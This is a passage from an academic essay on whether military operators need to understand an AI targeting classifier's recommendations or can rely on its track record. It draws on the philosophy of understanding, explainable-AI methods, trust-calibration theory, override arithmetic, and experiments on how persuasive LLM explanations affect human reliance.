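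4. Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case. For a compound with the label and night traffic but no radio emissions, she predicts a score of 0.65 and a recommendation.
5. Give the right explanation, q, when told that p. She picks out the label, the traffic and the radio emissions, and does not mention the high wall, which the system ignores.
6. Give the right explanation in a similar case. When a neighbouring compound scores 0.65, she works out that it must have the label and exactly one of the other inputs.

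An officer could manage the first two by rewording a paragraph on the screen. Emily Sullivan argues that none of the six goes beyond what ordinary knowledge requires. In an example that Morita discusses, old 9-volt batteries start a fire in a cardboard box. Sullivan thinks anyone who knows this could also conclude that AA batteries would not have started it.

Morita disagrees, and gives the example of Alice, who reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar because it is shaped like a pyramid. (A polar molecule has a slight positive charge on one side and a slight negative charge on the other.) Alice had to use her ability to judge textbooks to gain this knowledge, but she did not gain the ability to reason from shape to polarity. If she then learns that the water molecule is bent, she may have no idea whether it is polar. Similarly, Dorn may be an excellent judge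 of sources and still fail at the fourth and sixth abilities.

Some what-if questions are too easy to test understanding. In an example from Hu, another philosopher whom Morita answers, a child believes that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she had not. Hu says that she does not know why the car is moving, so knowing a cause already includes knowing the answers to some what-if questions. Morita replies that these answers come from knowing what "because" means. An examiner who shows an operator the words "because of the label" and asks what would have happened without the label is therefore mostly testing whether she knows what "because" means. A better question is what would have happened without the night traffic. An operator who relied on the word "because" would wrongly answer that the recommendation would have fallen.

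Hills's phrase "in the right sort of circumstances" doesn't settle whether an officer understands if he can do all six things in a classroom but none of them on a night shift. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* suggests an answer by distinguishing skills from mere abilities. People learn skills and use them deliberately, as a radiologist does when she looks for tumours in an x-ray, and a skill is better developed if it still works when the surroundings change. By this standard, an army should test its operators on unfamiliar compounds and under the pressure they will face.

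### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Many philosophers think that a grasp of dependence is just more knowledge. Peter Lipton called understanding "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". In a passage Páez quotes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Kareem Khalifa goes further, holding that a theory of how we know scientific explanations can capture every philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding without loss. Linda Zagzebski, Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard deny, for different reasons, that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

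Zagzebski argues that understanding is transparent, meaning that you cannot understand something without understanding that you do, although you may know something without knowing that you know it. If she were right, an officer could check her own understanding by introspection. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies with the example of a refrigerator. You find it dark and warm, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. But it may have short-circuited first, and somebody may then have unplugged it for fear of fire. You would feel the same sense of understanding whichever of these had stopped it.

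Kvanvig argues from a case of luck, in which a reader happens to pick the one accurate history book among many that are full of errors, and learns from it why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Many philosophers would say that she is too lucky to have knowledge, but Kvanvig says she still understands, because her beliefs are true and she grasps how they are connected. Grimm answers with the case of Becky, who sees a blacksmith's hammer hit a chestnut on an anvil and concludes that the blow shattered it. The blacksmith normally heats the anvil until the chestnut bursts, and times his swing so that the hammer only grazes it at that moment. This time he forgot to heat the anvil, so the blow did shatter the chestnut. Becky is right about the cause, but on 99 days out of 100 she would have been wrong, and Grimm concludes that she does not understand why the chestnut shattered.

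Suppose an explanation program identifies the decisive inputs correctly one time in ten, and today it is correct. An officer who believes the explanation could answer every what-if question about the recommendation. Kvanvig would presumably say that she understands the recommendation. Even if he is right, an army needs Grimm's stricter standard, because neither she nor her commander can tell when the program is correct.

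Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, argues that people can understand without knowing the causes and can know the causes without understanding. His example of the latter is the boy who knows that faulty wiring caused the fire. He proposes instead that understanding is a kind of cognitive achievement. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause, just as there are two ways to know a sum. Someone can rely on a calculator for the fact that 207 + 86 = 293, and accept on authority that it is a necessary truth, without seeing that it could not be otherwise. Likewise, the boy may simply accept that the wiring caused the fire, or he may grasp that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. In the second case Grimm credits him with some understanding, though less than the fire chief has.

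Grimm compares this to chopping onions. I understand to some extent why my eyes water if I know that the onions are responsible. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions understands it better, and could predict that an onion bred without those compounds would not have this effect. If we required the chemist's level of understanding, it is hard to see why we should not require the underlying physics as well.

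Both sides want the operator to grasp what depends on what, so an army does not have to wait for the dispute to end. Grimm's point about degrees of understanding also explains why an officer can judge a recommendation without an engineer's knowledge of the system.

### What the operator has to grasp

In the three-input case, Weir needed four kinds of information to judge the recommendation: which inputs it depended on, where evidence was lacking, what would change the result, and what goal and threshold the developers had built in. Some of the dependencies, such as the age of the label, do not appear in the score, much as Galileo's law does not show its dependence on the planet. We can test whether each kind of information is necessary by removing it while keeping the other three as intact as possible.

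Suppose first that she does not know how much each input contributed. She knows that the label is old, that the traffic footage is recent and that an analyst could check only one of them before the deadline, but she has no way to choose between them. If she has the analyst recheck the traffic and he finds that the lorries never came, she will have used her only check on something that could not have changed the outcome by itself.

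If she knows the contributions but not the limits of the evidence, she will treat the label as though someone had confirmed it last week, because a fresh label and a seven-year-old one both add 0.50. Gaps in the evidence are even easier to miss than its age. "No civilians recorded" may mean that a drone watched the gate for a week and saw none, or that nobody watched it, and both would look the same on her screen. Without knowing about the age and gaps, she could explain the score perfectly and still have no reason to doubt it.

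An officer may also know the contributions and the limits but not what would reverse the result, for example because the display leaves out the threshold. She is then uneasy because she knows that the label matters most and is old, but she cannot tell what new information should stop her from approving the attack. If she learns that the lorries belong to a dairy, she needs to know that the recommendation still holds, but would no longer hold if the dairy's drivers also account for the radio emissions. She needs this knowledge after approving the attack too, so that she can recognise a message that should make her call it off.

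The last item is the reason for the goal and the threshold. Perhaps the developers chose 0.60 to select compounds for a reconnaissance flight, where a mistake wastes an hour's fuel, and the army later used the same list to select targets. An officer who doesn't know this history will take a score above the threshold to mean the evidence is good enough, without asking what it is good enough for. She could not object that the threshold is too low for a strike in a town, because she would not see it as a choice.

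This may seem to ask too much of the operator, and the army should certainly try to fix the threshold and the old labels before she sees a recommendation. But nobody can anticipate every wholesaler, and if her only role is to confirm that the army prepared well, she is not judging this recommendation.

### Explanations that are partly false

Deep neural networks learn from examples and can have hundreds of billions of connections, so unlike Weir's system, they are usually too complex to explain exactly. Researchers therefore build a second, simpler model that imitates the network and use it to explain the network's output. Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) discusses a well-known method of this kind called LIME. It fits a simple linear formula, much like Weir's sum, to the network's behaviour in a limited range of circumstances, and uses the formula to identify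 the features that mattered most to a particular decision.

Critics object that such explanations are mere rationalizations, because the simple model calculates its answer in a completely different way from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that idealized models in science also misrepresent their subjects and still help people understand them. Catherine Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". Páez uses her idea to argue that explanations of opaque systems need not be entirely true, since he thinks entirely true ones are usually unattainable. Some philosophers take a middle position, that the central claims must be true but the rest need not be.

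This middle position suits an operator well if the central claims are the answers to her what-if questions. Suppose that a network produced the recommendation and that Weir's sum only approximates the network. It doesn't matter to her that the network never adds three numbers. But if the network would have withdrawn its recommendation without the radio emissions, and the sum predicts that the recommendation would stand, the explanation is false about exactly what she needs to know. The critics' first complaint, about the different method of calculation, therefore has little force here, but their second is serious whenever the sum and the network disagree on cases close to hers.

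The comparison with science also makes the software's simplified explanations look slightly better than they are. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, and they can use the van der Waals equation in some of those conditions. An officer with a simplified explanation often doesn't know where it becomes inaccurate. To find out, she would need someone to compare it with the original system on altered versions of cases like hers and tell her how often the two disagreed.

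Simplification also has to suit the person who will use the explanation. Páez endorses a complaint by Tim Miller and colleagues that many AI researchers design explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. Parole officers and doctors won't become computer scientists, so a more accurate explanation can leave them understanding less. Sometimes no approximation is needed. Cynthia Rudin, whom Fleisher cites, argues that for many uses a simple model is about as accurate as a neural network. In those cases an army could use the simple model to make the recommendation, and the explanation would describe the actual system.

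### When the link to the world is unknown

Weir might understand exactly how a system reaches its score and still not know whether its inputs have much to do with military stores. Fleisher uses Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for this problem of not knowing how the parts of a model are connected to the features of the world it tracks. For example, radio emissions add 0.15 to the score. This may be because supply depots use radios more than other buildings do, or because the stores in the training data all stood near a headquarters whose radios the sensors picked up. The answers to what-if questions about the score are the same in both cases, but in the second case radio emissions are no evidence that a compound on the other side of the country holds military stores.

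Understanding the model still helps her, because it shows her which link to ask about. If nobody has ever tested whether radio emissions indicate a store, she can set that input aside and see that the recommendation stands at 0.65. If the doubt concerns the label, the recommendation depends on resolving it. She cannot settle either doubt by studying the model more closely; she needs evidence about compounds, such as later inspections that compared the labels with what was inside.

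Fleisher adds that knowing the link would not remove all of a network's opacity, since the features it tracks may be so complex that they look arbitrary to people. An officer may then have strong evidence that a feature indicates stores without knowing why. She would have good grounds for relying on it in familiar conditions, but she could not say when it would stop working. With night traffic she can, because she knows it would stop indicating stores if daytime driving were banned.

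### Counterfactual explanations

If understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, it seems natural to give people some of the answers directly. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed this in 2017, calling such answers counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually small, that would have produced a different output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had earned £5,000 more. The bank can learn this by trying altered inputs, so nobody has to explain how the system works internally.

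The method's weakness is that many such statements are true at once. For Weir's compound at the threshold of 0.60, the system would not have made the recommendation without the label. It also would not have made it if both the traffic and the radio emissions had been missing. If the display showed only the second statement, Weir would probably conclude, though the statement is true, that the case relied on recent sensor data, and she would have no reason to ask how old the label was.

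Choosing the smallest change does not solve this, because which change is smallest depends on how the designer measures size. Removing the label is a smaller change than removing the traffic and the radio emissions if size is the number of inputs removed (one against two), but a larger change if size is the number of points taken from the score (0.50 against 0.30). By picking a measure, the designer decides, perhaps without noticing, whether officers will hear about the label.

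A loan applicant wants a different result next time, so she only needs to know one change she can make that would produce it. The officer wants to know whether the present result is right, so she needs to know about every weak point. In the three-input case, a display could give both statements. With twenty inputs, there are more than a million combinations one could remove, and someone has to choose among them. The officer is better off if she can test her own changes on the system, because she may know things about the town that the designer did not, such as that the old depot has new tenants.

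## Theory of trust in automation: when reliance is warranted

Captain Dorn has never changed an input to see what the system would do, and relies on its record alone. Human-factors researchers have long studied operators like him. They worry about misuse, which is relying on automation beyond what it can do, and about the opposite mistake, disuse, which is rejecting abilities it has. Lee and See describe an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

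### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable it is. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the current situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. Dorn's year of experience is information about performance. If he learned that the system adds points for night traffic, he would know something about its process. If he learned that the developers meant its list for reconnaissance flights, he would know its purpose and have a reason to trust it less for choosing targets.

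People infer one kind of information about a system from another, so an operator who sees good results tends to assume that the method is sound. Trust that rests on a single kind of information can be fragile. Dorn, for example, doesn't know why the system gets things right, so when it makes a mistake he can't tell whether the mistake is a fluke or the first of many.

The order in which people acquire these kinds of trust is less clear. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's study of operators adapting to new technology, whose trust began with trial and error, moved on to understanding and ended in faith. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites research that found almost the reverse, with people starting from an optimistic faith in automation and coming to rely on its performance as they got to know it. If Shen's sources are right, new operators most need a warning.

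Lee and See want trust to match capability in detail as well as on average. If the system's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% and Dorn's trust barely moved, his trust would have poor resolution. It would have functional specificity if he trusted the vehicle counts more than the radio readings because they are better, and temporal specificity if it dropped on foggy nights, when the drones detect less. If he had a separate degree of trust for each output, specificity would amount to discrimination. He can get partway there from the record alone, for instance by noticing that the errors cluster in towns, but he can only sort cases by features that somebody has recorded.

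### Trust that trustworthiness causes

Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021) consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so trust that matches the system's trustworthiness by luck does not count. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) report that researchers usually test for this by making a system better or worse and measuring whether people rely on it more or less.

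Dorn would pass such a test as long as he keeps hearing how the classifications turn out. If the army quietly gave him a worse version, he would learn of more mistakes and approve less readily. But if the army stopped inspecting compounds after strikes, his trust would stay high whatever happened to the system's accuracy. That trust would no longer be warranted, even if the system were as accurate as ever.

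The causal chain can also run through other people. Lee and See point out that we trust engineers mainly because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing anything about the particular engineer. Similarly, a relief officer's trust in a system she has never used can be warranted on her first night if evaluators tested the system in these conditions and would have withheld it if it had failed.

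Neither officer needs to know why the system classed this compound as a store. An operator's trust can therefore be fully warranted even if he does not understand a particular output at all.

### The case that a good record is enough

Several philosophers think that we should ask for nothing more. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which Koskinen (2023) describes, as a critic, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. It adapts an older theory on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Scientists may rely on a simulation that nobody can follow step by step, provided they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this:

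- **Verification and validation**, which check that the program computes what its makers intended and that its results agree with the world.
- **Robustness analysis**, which checks whether the results survive changes in the assumptions.
- **The history of earlier uses**, failures included.
- **Expert knowledge** of the subject.

These sources must be reliable in their turn. An army could gather all four for its classifier without explaining a single output.

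The philosopher Sam Baron argues that we should only trust machines in ways that don't require explanation. *Trust, Explainability and AI* (Baron, 2025) accepts that some other kinds of trust require it. In an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he gives the example of asking someone to feed your cat. If you trust them to act out of goodwill, you need some idea of why they act as they do. But a machine has no goodwill, so we shouldn't trust it in this way. A good track record is enough for more modest kinds of trust, such as using something without constantly questioning it. Baron imagines finding an alien device in a field that is excellent at suggesting recipes you like. After it has suggested enough good ones, you may rely on it, though nobody on Earth could explain it even in principle.

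Medicine offers more ordinary examples of trust without full understanding. *Trust in AI* mentions doctors who use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually stop. *Justifiability and AI* adds paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

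Shen puts the argument in a more exact form. Trusting a model always means trusting it to do something, which he calls a contract. The contract specifies the data the model will meet, the tasks it must perform on them and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then

P(success on the contract | B)

where B is all the evidence about how the model behaves. If there are plenty of samples from the conditions of use, one can run the model on them and measure how often it succeeds. Shen concludes that a look inside the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. What is both necessary and sufficient, in his view, is being able to run it at will.

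This is a strong case against requiring officers to know the inner workings of a neural network, but it supports Dorn less than it seems to. A person who can run a model at will can delete the lorries, run it again and see whether the recommendation stands, and so learn what the output depends on without opening the model. Dorn has seen only the outputs that came up on his shifts. Shen also grants that insight into a model's workings can make up for a shortage of data and can help when nobody has specified the contract well. An army at war may have both problems. Baron says in the interview that people subject to a machine's decision need an explanation that lets them challenge it, and the officer who must approve or refuse is in a similar position.

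### Who answers for an opaque instrument

Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use AI, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Scientists depend on their colleagues' work in the way Hardwig described, and the trust this requires can properly be placed only in someone who can take responsibility. Instruments used to fit this account easily. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers, and when a biologist uses a microscope she doesn't understand, she trusts the people who do.

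Koskinen argues that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how some AI systems work, so scientists who rely on them do so blindly. These systems have what Paul Humphreys calls "essential epistemic opacity", meaning that their processes are too fast and complex for a human being ever to know all the relevant details. Koskinen's example is a small, round, garishly coloured patch that Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When the printed patch appears in almost any scene, the software labels the picture a toaster, and the reason still isn't entirely clear. A good record on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness, and an enemy has every motive to look for others like it.

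Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but argues that opaque AI does not rule it out. A comparison with paracetamol supports him. A manufacturer can answer for the drug's effects without fully explaining how it works, because it can answer for the trials. The developers of a classifier could likewise take responsibility for their tests and the limits they place on its use. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly suggests making the people and institutions around an AI trustworthy, as well as the software.

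But an officer can also learn from how doctors prescribe paracetamol. They know who should not take it, such as some patients with liver disease, and they ask before prescribing it. They can do this without knowing how the drug relieves pain. The manufacturer vouches for the drug in general, and the doctor judges whether it suits this patient. With good test results, an army can likewise vouch for a system in general, but someone still has to judge whether its recommendation suits the particular situation.

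Ning Fan rejects Baron's conclusion and holds that an opaque system should not be trusted. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, provided there is a sound inductive basis for trust. This requirement matters in war, where conditions may change before anyone has collected many results.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi understand trust as reliance without monitoring, so an explanation helps if it gives people good grounds to stop checking. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* accepts this aim but warns that an explanation may lead people to stop checking without such grounds. Whether an operator should check at all depends on how well he checks, and simple arithmetic shows how well he needs to do it.

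### When overriding a machine helps

Take a decision with two options, such as "store" or "not a store", so that reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. Let a be the machine's accuracy, h the share of its errors that the operator overrides, and f the share of its correct outputs that he overrides. Each overridden error adds a right answer, and each overridden correct output removes one. The change in accuracy is therefore

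gain = h(1 − a) − fa

Suppose a machine is right on 900 of 1,000 compounds and the operator corrects half of its 100 errors, gaining 50 right answers. He improves on the machine's results only if he wrongly overrides fewer than 50 of its 900 correct outputs, or 5.6%. If the machine is right on only 600 compounds, correcting half of its errors gains 200 right answers, so he improves on its results if he wrongly overrides fewer than 200 of its 600 correct outputs, or a third.

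In general, overriding helps only when h/f is greater than a/(1 − a).

| Machine's accuracy | Ratio of h to f that the operator must exceed | Limit on f if he catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

If h equals f, the operator cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the gain from overriding is h(1 − 2a), which is negative whenever the machine is right more than half the time. Suppose Dorn knows that one output in ten is wrong and therefore refuses one in ten at random. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. His belief about the error rate is correct, but it doesn't help him identify which outputs are wrong, so without other information he should accept them all.

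To do better, he needs information about the particular case. In the earlier example, Captain Weir had such information from the trade register, which exposed five of the system's ten errors and cast doubt on one of its 90 correct classifications. Her ratio of h to f was 45, far above the 9 she needed. At the same ratio, she would still improve on a machine that is right 97% of the time, though a better machine's errors may well be harder to catch.

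The register would have helped even an officer who knew nothing about the system, as a defender of track records can point out. Any independent evidence about the compound can help an officer tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and so could a second classifier that makes different mistakes. Understanding the system helps mainly by showing where to look for such evidence, as when the analyst had time to recheck only one input.

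### Weighing the two errors

The formula so far treats striking a bakery and sparing a store as equally bad. Now consider only the recommendations to class a compound as a store, let a be the share of these that are correct, and suppose that acting on a wrong one is k times as bad as refusing a right one. The gain, counted in refused stores, becomes

gain = kh(1 − a) − fa

If k is 3, an officer who catches half the errors of a system that is right 90% of the time can refuse up to 17% of its correct recommendations and still do better than if she accepted every recommendation. If k is 10, the limit rises to 56%, which is higher than the share of errors she catches, so even refusing at random would be an improvement.

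When one recommendation in ten is wrong and each wrong strike counts ten times as much as a correct one, the wrong strike outweighs the nine correct ones, so approving everything is worse than approving nothing. Whoever set the threshold is at fault, because it lets the system recommend compounds on evidence too weak for this use. An officer who can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones may still find some that she should approve.

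The weights reverse when the system says "not a store" and an officer wants to attack anyway. With the same accuracy and a k of 10, an officer who catches half the errors can wrongly override at most 0.6% of the correct outputs before her overrides do more harm than good. She should therefore demand much stronger evidence before striking against the system's advice than before refusing a strike that it proposes. The arithmetic doesn't determine what k should be. Every threshold implies an exchange rate between civilians and stores, though some people will reject the idea of one altogether.

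### Confidence scores as a rival to understanding

Dorn could also get information about each case from the machine itself. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to every output. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that outputs with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Calibrated scores would let an operator tell more reliable outputs from less reliable ones without understanding anything about why the system reached its answer.

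Suppose 800 of 1,000 recommendations have a score of 0.98 and the other 200 have a score of 0.58. If the scores are calibrated, 784 of the first group and 116 of the second are correct. The average accuracy is still 90%, but Dorn now knows that 84 of the 100 errors are in the smaller group.

How he should use the score depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong strike and a refused store are equally bad, he should still accept the weaker recommendations, because 58% of them are correct, and use the score only to choose which compounds an analyst should look at again. If a wrong strike is three times as bad as a refused store, he should refuse any recommendation with a score below 0.75. He then avoids 84 wrong strikes, which would be as bad as 252 refused stores, and refuses 116 stores. He has caught 84% of the errors and refused 13% of the correct recommendations, without being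 able to say what any of them depended on.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that operators need understanding, and it largely succeeds where the scores stay calibrated. But scores that are calibrated for one set of cases may not be calibrated for the next. After a ban on daytime driving moves deliveries to the night, the system will give some bakeries high scores, and the scores will not show that conditions have changed. In Shen's terms, people can no longer measure the system's success from samples and have to infer it from other evidence. An officer who knows that the recommendation is based on night traffic will see at once why the ban matters, but Dorn, who doesn't know this, may hear about the ban without connecting it to the recommendation on his screen.

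Stale inputs are a problem even when the scores are calibrated overall. For example, a system might give 200 recommendations a score of 0.9. The 100 based on fresh database labels are right 98% of the time, and the 100 based on old labels are right 82% of the time, so the average is 90%, which matches the score. If a wrong strike counts ten times as much as a correct one, an officer who sees only the score should refuse all 200. An officer who also sees the labels' dates, and knows that the recommendations depend mostly on the labels, can approve the 100 with fresh labels and refuse the rest.

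The developers should add the label's age as an input and recalibrate, but someone first has to realise that age matters. Recalibrating also requires inspections of what was really in the buildings, which are hard to get after an air strike. Even if Weir understands that an old label is less reliable than a new one, she may not know how much less, whereas a well-tested score would give her a figure. Officers should therefore have both a well-tested score and an understanding of the recommendation.

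### Problems with no fixed right answer

This arithmetic assumes that a recommendation is either right or wrong. Benk and Sokol think research on trust has relied far too heavily on this assumption. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was accurate and the hiker's trust was well placed, yet we learn little from this about whether the decision was good.

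Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the possible states and their consequences are known, and any missing probabilities could in principle be found. In a large world, people may not know what could happen, what their options are or even what they want. Calibrating trust requires a way to tell which outputs are correct, a standard that doesn't change while the person uses the system, and a settled list of goals and options. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world decisions often lack all of these. The machine may even change what its user wants, which would also change the standard for judging its advice.

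They also separate three levels of decision: what to choose, how to choose, and which goals and options to consider. Following a machine's recommendation is a strategy at the second level, a form of delegation. Other strategies include following a rule or proceeding in small steps. An officer who asks only whether to trust the system may never consider other options, such as flying a drone over the compound and deciding tomorrow.

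Guo and colleagues define proper reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the probabilities and the value of each outcome. A critic could cite such work to argue that the theory of calibration only needs better mathematics. Benk and Sokol reply that this approach works only once someone has settled what the problem is. They seem right, although Lee and See's category of purpose already covers part of their complaint. It covers, for example, the hiker who needed a safe path but used a tool built to find the shorter one.

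Military recommendations can involve both kinds of problem. An inspection could reveal whether a compound holds supplies, so calibration and the override formula apply to that question. Whether to attack it tonight also depends on what the enemy will do next and how the town will react, and a record of correct classifications is little help with that decision. Benk and Sokol argue, without offering an experiment, that researchers have applied calibration beyond its proper range, but they do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

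### Testing a single recommendation from a language model

People increasingly ask language models for advice on questions whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to examine one such recommendation by itself, which is to test how far it holds up when the question changes.

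1. Ask the same question ten more times. If the answer varies, the recommendation has no warrant.
2. Ask it in other words, swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse. If the preference changes, it again has no warrant.
3. Ask about narrower cases, such as engineering students. If the preference changes here, the warrant is conditional.
4. Ask about broader or neighbouring cases, such as high-school students. A change at this stage leaves basic warrant, and a recommendation that passes every test has strong warrant.

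Vardi and Sedoc ran the tests on 100 everyday and professional questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 25 recommendations without warrant, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave 81. Recommendations tended to have stronger warrant on questions where people agreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. For a separate set of 40 questions, experts had decided beforehand which category each should fall into. The tests matched the experts' category exactly for 30% to 60% of these questions, depending on the model, so the categories are still rough.

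The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for testing their answers. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets at a 1,000-seat venue. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers, then changed them when asked again or in different words. Another model reported only 45% confidence in its answer about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but passed every test.

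A recommendation can pass all these tests and still be wrong. A model that relies on a seven-year-old label will do so however anyone words the question. Human agreement is also weak evidence that a recommendation is right, since people can share a mistake. The tests are more useful when a recommendation fails the third, because the failure reveals a condition the recommendation depends on. An officer who finds that a model would no longer recommend an attack if families lived next door knows to check whether any do before she approves it.

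In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) wants the record of every important decision in work delegated to AI to include a condition of this kind, stating what would have made the decision go the other way in a form that someone else can test. In his example, a programming agent reports that it kept the newer of two versions of a file. If it adds that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists, a reviewer can check that claim. A made-up reason might fail the check, whereas a report without a reason gives the reviewer nothing to look for. Lumbroso's evidence comes mostly from his own projects, and he offers it as illustration. His rule would still improve the army's log of approvals, in which Dorn's and Weir's approvals look the same. If each had to enter what would have made them refuse, any reader could see that Weir had judged the compound and Dorn only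 the system.

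## Controlled experiments: what explanations do to understanding and reliance

An army could attach an explanation to every recommendation and hope that Captain Dorn would start to judge compounds as Captain Weir does. Researchers have tested how explanations affect people's decisions, mostly by asking volunteers from online panels everyday questions, such as whether an applicant should get a loan.

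### How researchers measure reliance

In the standard experiment, participants see a case, such as a student's study hours and absences, along with a machine's prediction of whether the student will pass. One group sees only the prediction, while another also sees an explanation. Everyone then gives their own answer. The researchers know how the student actually did, so they can count how often people follow correct predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. Following a wrong prediction is called overreliance.

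An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose the machine is right about 70 students in 100, and people without an explanation follow 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 68 answers right. Now suppose an explanation raises both rates by ten points. They get 72 right, but only because the machine is usually right, as the override formula implies. They also accept 21 wrong predictions instead of 18. If the explanation had helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones, the gap between the two rates would have widened.

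### Narratives from a language model

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. They recruited 320 people online and gave each person 20 cases. Half the participants judged whether a student would pass a class, and half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions and was right in roughly two thirds of the student cases and three quarters of the income cases.

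For each of the two tasks, one group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also read a narrative, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The researchers produced the extreme version by asking the model for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each of the eight groups had 40 people. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

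In one case, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a manager who worked only 28 hours a week. Its neutral narrative played down the short week on the grounds that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The propaganda version described the short week as a strategic choice.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive narratives would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of presentation. Reliance did differ significantly, and people followed the model more often when they read a neutral narrative than when they saw the prediction alone. Reliance also rose with persuasive narratives, though not by a statistically significant amount, and it seemed to drop back with propaganda. No type of narrative noticeably changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

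Marusich and colleagues then compared reliance on right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction distinguished between the two to a fair degree, following the model more often when it was right. With narratives, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be confirmed by another experiment. It also doesn't fully explain why accuracy stayed the same. If the model is right 70% of the time and both rates rise by five points, accuracy should rise by two points. With 80 people for each kind of presentation, the researchers could easily have missed a change that small.

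Propaganda also slowed people down, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. About 30% of participants beat the model's accuracy when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral narrative, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive kinds of narrative, but this difference could be due to chance.

The participants were lay people making low-stakes guesses, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences in tone between the three kinds of narrative, but they did not show the new texts to participants. A more important limit is that, in the paper's printed samples, GPT-4o's narratives list reasons for its prediction and never include what would have reversed it. Unsurprisingly, a list of reasons in favour makes people more likely to agree. We learn little from the experiment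 about explanations that contain what Weir needed to know.

### What became of the findings of 2021

Gagan Bansal and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered law-school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

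In the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who saw the model as a simple formula with all its weights were better at predicting its outputs. But they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that people had too much information to take in. This complicates the case for giving officers more information, even when it helps them predict what a model will recommend.

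In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues treat these two studies as conflicting evidence on whether explanations increase trust. In their own experiment, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first estimate, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. Some also saw which factors influenced the model's estimates in general or its estimate for that couple, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

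The measure was the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the machine's estimate as a share of the distance between that estimate and their own first one. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the machine's 80% and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of one half. Neither kind of explanation reliably increased this weight. Learning the outcomes increased it much more, but improved people's predictions only modestly. Some people moved past the machine's estimate, and others moved away from it, especially after they had followed it and been wrong.

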